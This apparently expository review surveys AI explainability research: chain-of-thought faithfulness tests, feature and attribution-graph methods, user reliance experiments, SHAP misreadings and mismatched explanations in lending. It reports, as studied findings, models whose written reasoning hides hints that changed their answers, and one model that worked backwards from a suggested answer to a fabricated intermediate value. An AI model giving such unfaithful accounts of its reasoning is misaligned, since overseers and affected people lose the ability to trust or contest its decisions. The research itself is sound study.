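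Barez and colleagues consider reasoning faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose everything relevant that influenced the answer. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and one file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes that the applicant's debt is high for their income and refuses the loan. The statement about debt may be true and may have affected the decision. But if deleting the note turns the refusal into an approval, the explanation omitted a decisive factor.

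### Planting a hint

Researchers run this kind of test on a large scale by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an early version from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

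The 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download.

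Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each hint, which pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. The fidelity rate is then

$$\text{fidelity rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

One of the six hints only reordered the options. The other five added text and influenced 10,276 answers. Young used two automatic procedures to judge the reasoning behind these answers. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other language models.

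| Model | Parameters used per token | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 billion | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 11 billion | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 billion | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 68.3% | 98.9% |
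| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 3 billion | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 billion | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Model size explained almost none of the variation. GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion parameters per token and came second, while QwQ-32B uses 32 billion and came second to last. The kind of hint made a large difference.

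| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the row for the professor, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint and then give an independent argument for the same option. Whether this counts as disclosure is debatable, and the definition chosen changes the result by more than 40 percentage points.

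The definition may also partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that the judge applied a broader criterion, that the hints were more explicit, and that the provider may have updated the model. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which procedure was right. The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters of each text, or roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median reasoning text from OLMo-3-7B-Think was 3,818 tokens long, so it could miss an acknowledgement in a long text.

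Some reasoning that leaves out the hint may be accurate, because the model may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer to 6% of questions after any harmless rewording, and moves to each of the other three options equally often. It will then land on the hinted option in about 2% of cases by chance. If 20% of its answers appear to follow the hint, about a tenth of those had nothing to do with it, and reasoning that leaves it out is correct in those cases. One run per question and hint isn't enough to identify them.

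Many products show only the final answer, so users may see less than the researchers did. A cruder keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the models may have left out the hint simply because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons.

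Other studies have found similar gaps. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) reports systematic underreporting in more than 9,000 tests of 11 models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that fidelity also depends on where and how a model receives a cue. This matters for a lender whose model looks up records, because the decisive note may be in a record rather than the request.

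Training a model to reason seems to make it more likely to mention misleading cues. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B mentioned the professor 81.7% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which had no such training. The study also found that many models failed to mention a misleading cue in the 67% to 76% of cases where it left a correct answer unchanged. These omissions are harder to interpret, because the cue may have played no part in the answer.

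### How much an omission matters

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything in a computation spread over a whole network. Many of the reasoning texts that a hint test had flagged passed when they applied other measures of fidelity, and for some models more than half did. Their objection is reasonable when a text leaves out a minor influence. It is less useful to the applicant whose file contained the manager's note, because the text leaves out what they would need to contest the refusal.

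METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked instead in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) whether written reasoning is reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its reasoning. The researchers therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. They attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and whose answers were whole numbers too hard to guess. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

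To find out which clues required written reasoning, the researchers asked each model to solve the clues without it. They classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the right answer at most 1% of the time. They collected 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of fidelity. For example, if a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, add 7 and answer 23. This explanation counts as faithful because it includes the calculation, even though the model invented the source. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make the models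 use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

METR also gave another language model the problem and the written reasoning, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the first model had used one. The second model recognised 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those without. Even unfaithful reasoning therefore contains useful evidence, but the second model's flags are less reliable when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

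Barez and colleagues are more worried about people who treat written reasoning as an explanation without checking it. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They concede that such text can be useful even when it is unfaithful. A model may identify a disease from similar cases in its training data and then justify the diagnosis with textbook knowledge, which a doctor can verify. This check tells the doctor whether the diagnosis is reasonable, but not whether the model would identify an unusual case.

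METR and Barez and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. METR accepts that nobody should take written reasoning at face value, and Barez and colleagues want to keep using it for communication. Their disagreement depends mostly on the kind of task. A model probably has to write out a plan with many steps in some form, but it can prefer one applicant's surname without mentioning it. Many of the influences that a refused applicant would want to know about are similarly simple, so METR's reassuring figure does not apply to them.

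Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether the answer depends on the written steps, for example by deleting or rephrasing one and running the model again. A rephrased text may be unlike anything the model would write, which causes the same problem as grey patches on a photograph. The lender can test the manager's note more easily, by deleting it from the file and seeing whether the decision changes, preferably over several runs.

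### Splitting internal activity into features

A test like this requires someone to already suspect the note. Researchers who study a model's internal activity hope to find influences that nobody suspected. But neurons are hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons.

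A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It turns the model's activity *x* at some point into a much longer list of features *a*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activity from the list. Leaving out constant terms, this can be written as

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights *W* to make this sum small:

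$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty for active features})$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. In October 2023, Anthropic reported using this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. People name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

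The preference for few features makes the result readable, but it can misdescribe the model. Suppose two neurons both have an activity of 1. The features "loan" and "French" could account for one neuron each, or a single feature, "loan letter in French", could account for both. Both descriptions reconstruct the activity perfectly, but training favours the single feature if the penalty counts active features. If later layers use the two neurons separately, the single feature merges two things that the model keeps apart.

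In larger autoencoders and similar networks, features tend to become narrower. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A reader would probably expect a feature labelled "say 'during'" to be active in all twelve.

### A stand-in for the model

A list of active features doesn't show how they lead to an answer. To show this, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, which is the basis of the trace of 36 + 59. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, using considerable computing power. It takes the activity entering each layer as input and predicts the output of the layer's block of neurons, using features that can also contribute to later layers. The researchers then replaced the blocks of neurons with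 these features but kept the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not describe all text. Small errors at each layer can add up to a gap of this size. If each of 17 replaced layers had an independent 4% chance of changing the chosen token, about half of the completions (0.96¹⁷) would still match. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%, almost twice the 11.5% for the small model, even though the replacement had three times as many features.

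To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each token takes information from. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the corrections guarantee it.

The loan formula shows why this match proves little. The lender computes 0.5 × income − debt, and a poor copy computes 0.4 × income − debt. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the copy gives 6 instead of 10. Adding a correction of 4 makes the two scores equal at that income. If the applicant's income rises to 44, the lender's score becomes 12 and the lender approves the loan. The corrected copy gives 17.6 − 10 + 4 = 11.6, which is still too low for approval.

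The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features, tokens, corrections and possible outputs, and the lines show how strongly one node affects another. A correction has no lines leading into it, so the graph doesn't show what produced it. One representative graph scored 0.61 out of 1 on a measure that rewards complete paths from input to output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so the researchers remove the weaker ones. For another prompt, a graph reduced to 55 nodes scored 0.70 on a more lenient measure, while a version with 236 nodes scored 0.87.

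Freezing attention hides some of the most interesting steps. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that features marking the correct option led to B, but not how the model knew which option was correct. The same gap appears when a prompt suggests an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and suggested a final answer of 4. Since the last step was to multiply by 5, the model worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed this backward step, but could not show why the model attended to the suggestion.

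A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it in that model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. In the cosine example, they changed the suggested answer, and the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, a wrong suggestion did not change its answer, and the graph showed the model calculating the root.

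Broader tests are less encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected replacement and the original in the same way and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The features were also trained on one particular network, so they need checking again on a quantized copy, which stores its numbers at lower precision.

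Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. These examples show that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

Even a successful trace is only one possible description of a computation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating it, much as one might add hours on a clock face. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are essentially rougher and finer versions of that method. The two accounts differ partly in terminology, but neither includes a step in which the model carries the 1.

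## What users do with an explanation

Even a correct explanation can lead its reader to a wrong belief or a bad decision. A user may accept bad advice from the model or reject good advice. They may also wrongly believe that they understand the model, or mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

In most experiments on this subject, a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Explanations are supposed to reduce both. For example, a loan officer who sees why a model recommends refusing a loan should be better able to tell whether refusing it is right.

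Users' accuracy alone does not show whether explanations have led them to accept more wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases. Each case is a yes-or-no question, so users who reject wrong advice give the right answer. Without explanations, users accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, and answer 78 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, and answer 80 correctly.

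| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Accuracy rises by 2 points, but users now catch 4 errors instead of 10. They would have got 80 cases right by accepting everything without reading it.

Whether explanations raise accuracy in such a case depends on the adviser. Suppose the adviser is right with probability *p*, and explanations raise the acceptance of right advice by Δ*a* and of wrong advice by Δ*b*. Accuracy then changes by

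$$p\,\Delta a - (1-p)\,\Delta b$$

which is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.02 in the example. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, the same users gain nothing from the explanations. If it is right 70% of the time, they lose 2 points. The same explanation can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, even if people respond to it in the same way.

One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. In the example, explanations prevent 8 rejections of right advice but cause 6 more acceptances of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm rises from 32 units to 36, even though accuracy improves.

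Over-reliance is also hard to measure, because a person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the wrong one. It notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Many experiments record only the final decision, so their over-reliance figures include some people who would have made the same mistake alone. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still fair, because such people should be about equally common in each group.

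### Experiments with and without explanations

Early user studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, who could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

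Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people to decide whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or, in some groups, a phrase chosen by a person. For the LSAT, it was a short argument adapted from a preparation book or written by the researchers. Each group had about 100 people. Participants received feedback after each answer and a bonus for accuracy.

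| Task | AI alone | People alone, in pilot tests | Effect of explaining the recommended answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 87% | People became less accurate |
| Book reviews | 84% | 85% | People became 5% more accurate |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 67% | People became less accurate |

On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than the AI alone or people working alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence only and 88% with highlights for the recommended answer (p = 0.24). Explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, so the net difference was small.

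Book reviews were an exception. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, and that seeing such mistakes made people more cautious. They add that other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

The researchers also tried to discourage blind agreement by explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. The LSAT questions had four options, so someone who rejected a wrong recommendation still had to find the right answer.

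In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

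Explanations may still matter in some cases. Almost 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner came from real differences between experiments, not sampling error. The effects of explanations that help on one task and hurt on another could cancel out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test combinations such as a particular type of explanation with a particular type of AI.

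The relative skill of the person and the AI made a clear difference. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
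| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may be least useful to the people who seem to need them most. For example, someone who cannot recognise a fake review will also find it hard to judge whether the words an explanation highlights are evidence of one.

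In a more recent trial, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice on each car, and its advice matched the verdict of three automotive experts for 12 of the 16. Half of the participants also saw a short text explaining the advice.

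| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. The result passed the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but its two-sided 95% interval just reaches the value for no effect. Participants clearly accepted more of the correct advice (p = 0.007). They also caught fewer errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible, with an interval for the odds of catching an error that runs from 31% lower to 20% higher.

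Half of the participants also saw separate judgements that the same model had made from the photographs and from the technical details. When the two judgements agreed, these participants caught only 25.0% of the wrong advice, while those who could not see the judgements caught 37.5%. Agreement was not a sign of accuracy, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. When the judgements conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have treated the two judgements as independent evidence, even though both came from the same model.

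The most successful group, which saw everything, made 66.9% of its decisions correctly, compared with the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice. Across all groups, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of decisions and accepted wrong advice in about 15%, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance. Explanations therefore improved accuracy by reducing unwarranted distrust, without making people noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong.

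An explanation can also make users distrust a model. For example, a loan officer who saw the −15 for income under model B, the lender's formula with both income and tax, might think the model penalises high earners and override a sound recommendation.

### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, because people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, each correct answer pays 50 cents, and checking always leads to the right answer. Checking is then worth an average of 10 cents per recommendation. If a correct answer pays only one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

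On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that the explanations in many earlier experiments did not do this. Answering a reading-comprehension question, for example, takes about as much effort as reading and assessing an AI's written argument for an answer.

Five experiments with 731 people in total tested the idea using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so users could check the suggestion by following the path instead of searching the whole maze.

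In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not measurably in the others. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no difference, the reduction was 1.74 for the largest mazes (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). For the medium mazes it was 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08), so the paths may or may not have helped there.

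In the second experiment, another group received the path in words ("left, up, right"). They over-relied more than the group shown highlights, in both the medium and large mazes. In an exploratory comparison, the written paths were no better than no explanation. This experiment is probably the clearest evidence for the argument, because the words and the highlights gave the same path and differed mainly in the effort needed to check it.

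To make mistakes even more obvious, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. If the true rate of over-reliance were 5% and the 45 cases were independent, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no over-reliance.

In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance was also lower when participants had more to gain from checking, with each correct maze paying 50 cents instead of one cent. In a final experiment, 76 participants placed a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

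Mazes are an unusually favourable case because a path from the start to an exit that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right. A list of feature attributions does not prove that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and a correct counterfactual does not prove that the lender's decision is good.

The used-car trial partly fits the argument. Mishra and colleagues point out that their explanations described how the system had reached its advice but gave no more evidence about the car. The explanations therefore didn't make prices easier to check, and people did not catch more errors. People did accept more of the right advice, but easier checking does not explain this, because it should also have helped them catch more of the wrong advice.

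The review and LSAT experiments fit this argument less well. Highlighted words do not save much effort if the reader still has to look for contrary evidence in the rest of the review. Explanations should therefore make little difference, but for beer reviews and LSAT questions they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. They seem to have made the wrong advice more convincing without making it easier to check. For book reviews, the mistakes were already easy to spot, so the argument does not predict the improvement that Bansal and colleagues found.

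Vaccaro and colleagues did not sort their experiments by how easy the explanations were to check, so their average neither supports nor refutes the argument. It does show that an explanation alone is not enough. Before using one to prevent over-reliance, a designer should know what mistake a user could find in it and how long that would take.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, measures such as delaying the AI's explanation reduced over-reliance but also made people accept less of the right advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so choosing a design by user satisfaction would have led to the wrong choice.

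### The feeling of having understood

Explanations can make an AI's assistance seem more helpful without significantly improving users' accuracy. Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's assistance had helped them. More participants agreed in the groups that saw explanations chosen or written by people and adapted to the AI's confidence than in the groups that saw only its confidence: 70% against 57% for beer reviews, 65% against 49% for book reviews, and 63% against 45% for the LSAT. Accuracy was not significantly higher with these explanations on any of the three tasks.

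Finding an explanation useful is different from believing that one understands the model. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate their understanding. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how something works until they have to explain it.

"Placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, can increase trust in a system, according to an experiment by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues that Mishra and colleagues cite. An invented example is "The system refused this loan because its analysis did not support approval". Genuine explanations may increase trust partly in the same way, so a trial that compares them only with no explanation cannot show how much of the effect comes from their content.

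Explanations may also distract people from the case itself. Mishra and colleagues report that, in research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw how a model reached its prediction could become less likely to notice large errors. These participants examined the model's reasoning when they should have been looking at the case.

One can test understanding by asking for a prediction. The refused loan applicant has read that income contributed +5 and debt −2, and may feel that the refusal now makes sense. But would an income of 43 have been enough? The two numbers contain neither the weight on income nor the approval threshold, so the applicant cannot work out the answer. (It would not, because the score would be 21.5 − 10 = 11.5, and approval requires 12.)

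Bansal and colleagues warn that results from tasks such as guessing a model's output can be misleading about how well people make decisions with the model's help. A loan officer might predict every recommendation correctly and still not know which ones are wrong.

Organisations can have the same false confidence as individual users. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability" while nobody properly examines the true reasons for decisions. A bank could attach a chart to every refusal and count this as oversight, even if no employee ever used the charts to find or correct a mistake.

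### Mistaking the model for the world

Someone can understand a model perfectly and still draw a false conclusion from it. Martens and colleagues point out that "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not credit-worthy?" are different questions. A model often relies on proxies, which are features that help predict an outcome but don't cause it. A hypothetical lender's model might give lower scores to people who apply late at night because they repay less often. An applicant could then raise their score by applying at noon, but this would not make them more able to repay.

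Researchers also mistake explanations of a model for findings about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. Of these, 150 used one of the methods to explain a model, including 109 in leading journals. Of those 150, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model.

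Most of these conclusions were that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that certain features matter most. For example, some papers used SHAP to make claims about which smartphone features customers prefer or what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. One paper recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary least squares, the standard method for estimating linear relationships.

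Such a conclusion is right only if the model describes the data correctly and the explanation describes the model correctly. Ragodos and colleagues tested both steps together on simulated data. They generated outcomes from linear formulas, so they knew each feature's marginal effect, meaning how much the outcome changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. They trained models on the data, explained them with SHAP and LIME, and checked whether the explanations gave the correct signs, order of importance and set of most important features.

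The explanations typically did not match the true effects and often had the wrong sign, and the match got worse with more features. The explanations failed even when a model predicted well, had all the relevant features, and none of those features were correlated. Ragodos and colleagues chose linear formulas because a method that fails on simple relationships is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones.

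Part of this failure follows from the definition of SHAP. In the lender's original model, an applicant who earns 20 gets a SHAP value of 0.5 × (20 − 30) = −5 for income. An analyst who reads this as "income has a negative effect" has the sign wrong, although the model and the calculation are correct. If incomes are spread evenly around the average, half of all applicants get a negative value for income.

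Ragodos and colleagues recommend dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. In this example, dividing the SHAP value of −5 by the difference of −10 gives 0.5, the weight in the formula. Plotting many applicants' SHAP values against their incomes would also show a rising line. An analyst can therefore avoid this mistake without giving up SHAP, and the high rate of wrong signs comes partly from misreading individual values.

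Correlated features are harder to handle. For model B, dividing the SHAP value of −15 by the income gap of 10 gives −1.5, even though applicants who earn more get better scores. The analyst could not detect this problem from high accuracy on real applicants, because models A and B give those applicants the same scores.

Averaging the explanations of several accurate models brought them closer to the true effects in the simulations. Combining SHAP and LIME for the same model did not work, perhaps because both explanations reflect the same model's errors about the data. Ragodos and colleagues also tried their remedies on real loan applications and compared the results with those of an econometric study. They concluded that the remedies help to varying degrees but do not remove the problem.

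Even a correct marginal effect does not establish a cause. It may reflect something missing from the data, as with the people who applied for loans at night. Ragodos and colleagues therefore recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. For example, a hotel manager who learns that a satisfaction model relies heavily on breakfast ratings could improve breakfast at a few randomly chosen hotels and compare guest satisfaction there with satisfaction at the other hotels.

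## Matching an explanation to the model and inputs behind a decision

A reader usually cannot tell whether an explanation describes the system that made the decision. A lender may compute the explanation weeks after refusing an application, when the applicant complains, and on a different computer from the one that scored it. The explainer (the program that runs the explanation method) then has to find or rebuild the model state and the input used for the decision. If it gets either wrong, there is a state mismatch, and the explanation can be false even though the method works correctly.

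### The path of one decision

A loan application usually passes through several programs before the lender refuses it. If a clerk corrects a typing error in the raw data, such as the form or the payslips, after the decision, an explainer that reads the corrected file uses different data from the data behind the decision. The lender may also keep stored features, which are inputs it computes in advance and refreshes from time to time, such as average monthly income. The explainer may read the latest value instead of the one used in the decision.

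Preprocessing then converts these values into the form that the model expects. Suppose the loan model takes income as a number of standard deviations from the mean, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. An income of 40 becomes 1, and each standard deviation adds 5 points to the score. If the explainer uses a mean of 32 instead, the same income becomes 0.8 and the score is 9 instead of 10. The applicant's file and the model's weights are both correct, so checking them would not reveal the error.

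The model that the lender runs on live applications may be a compressed copy of the one its developers trained and explained. The lender then applies a decision rule to the model's output. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this output from the outcome, which depends on whether the output passes a threshold. If the lender refused the loan using a threshold of 12 and the explanation is computed with 13, the attributions of the score are still right, but the counterfactual gives the income needed for approval as 46 instead of 44.

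*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) explains the whole "decision service" so that its explanations also cover rules outside the model, such as a blacklist. Such an explainer often has no access to training data, which LIME normally uses to decide how far to alter each number. TrustyAI's version of LIME instead draws altered values from a normal distribution centred on the original value, with a standard deviation of 1% of that value.

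For an applicant with a debt of 9, the standard deviation is only 0.09, so the explanation would miss the lender's 6-point deduction for debts above 10.

### A stale income

Suppose the refused applicant earns 40, but the system scores the application using 36, the stored figure from before a pay rise. By the time the applicant asks for an explanation, the lender has updated its data, so the explainer uses 40.

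| | Decision | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 40 |
| Debt | 10 | 10 |
| Score | 8 | 10 |
| Income's attribution | +3 | +5 |
| Debt's attribution | −2 | −2 |
| Debt low enough for approval | 6 | 8 |

Both scores are below 12, so checking only that the explainer reproduces the refusal would not reveal the mismatch. The applicant might follow the advice and reduce the debt to 8, but if the system still used the old income, it would compute 18 − 8 = 10 and refuse again.

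The lender can catch this mismatch by storing the score with the decision. The later attributions and the background's mean score of 7 add up to 7 + 5 − 2 = 10, but the stored score is 8. An explanation that matches the decision must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove a match, because different inputs can give the same score. An income of 40 with a debt of 12 also scores 8, with attributions of +5 and −4.

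The applicant could not tell even from the correct explanation that the income was out of date, because "Income: +3" looks the same whether the income figure is right or wrong. The explanation should therefore show the value and its date, for example "income of 36, recorded in March: +3". In this case, correcting the income would not be enough to secure the loan. But if the pay rise had brought the applicant's income to 44, the old figure would have been the only reason for the refusal. An explainer that used 44 would compute a score of 12, which means approval, so it could not explain the refusal.

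### Compared with whom?

The background has to match too, since changing it can reverse an explanation. Suppose the explainer compares the applicant with approved applicants instead of all applicants, and approved applicants have a mean income of 60 and a mean debt of 12. Both attributions then change sign. Income's goes from +5 to 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10, and debt's goes from −2 to −(10 − 12) = +2.

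| Background | Mean income | Mean debt | Mean score | Income | Debt |
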